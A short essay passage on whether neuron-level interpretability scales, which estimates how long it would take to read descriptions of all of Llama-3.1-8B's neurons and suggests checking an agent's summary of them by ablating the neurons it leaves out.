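Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between models' abilities and people's understanding of how they work may widen as models grow, but Cammarata expects size to help. In passages that thezvi quotes, he reports finding similarly clean neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. If he is right, a description of the network may be easier to find, but it would be no shorter.

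Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write their descriptions of neurons, so writing them no longer depends on human labour. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. At 20 words each, descriptions of all of them would total about nine million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 15 working weeks to read.

In practice, people would probably ask an agent to consult the catalogue. If someone wanted to know why a model had refused a request, the agent might find several hundred relevant neurons and reply with a paragraph. The paragraph would be short and easy to understand, but the person would have to trust the agent's judgement about which neurons to leave out. They could check that judgement without reading the catalogue by deleting everything the paragraph omits and seeing whether the model still refuses.
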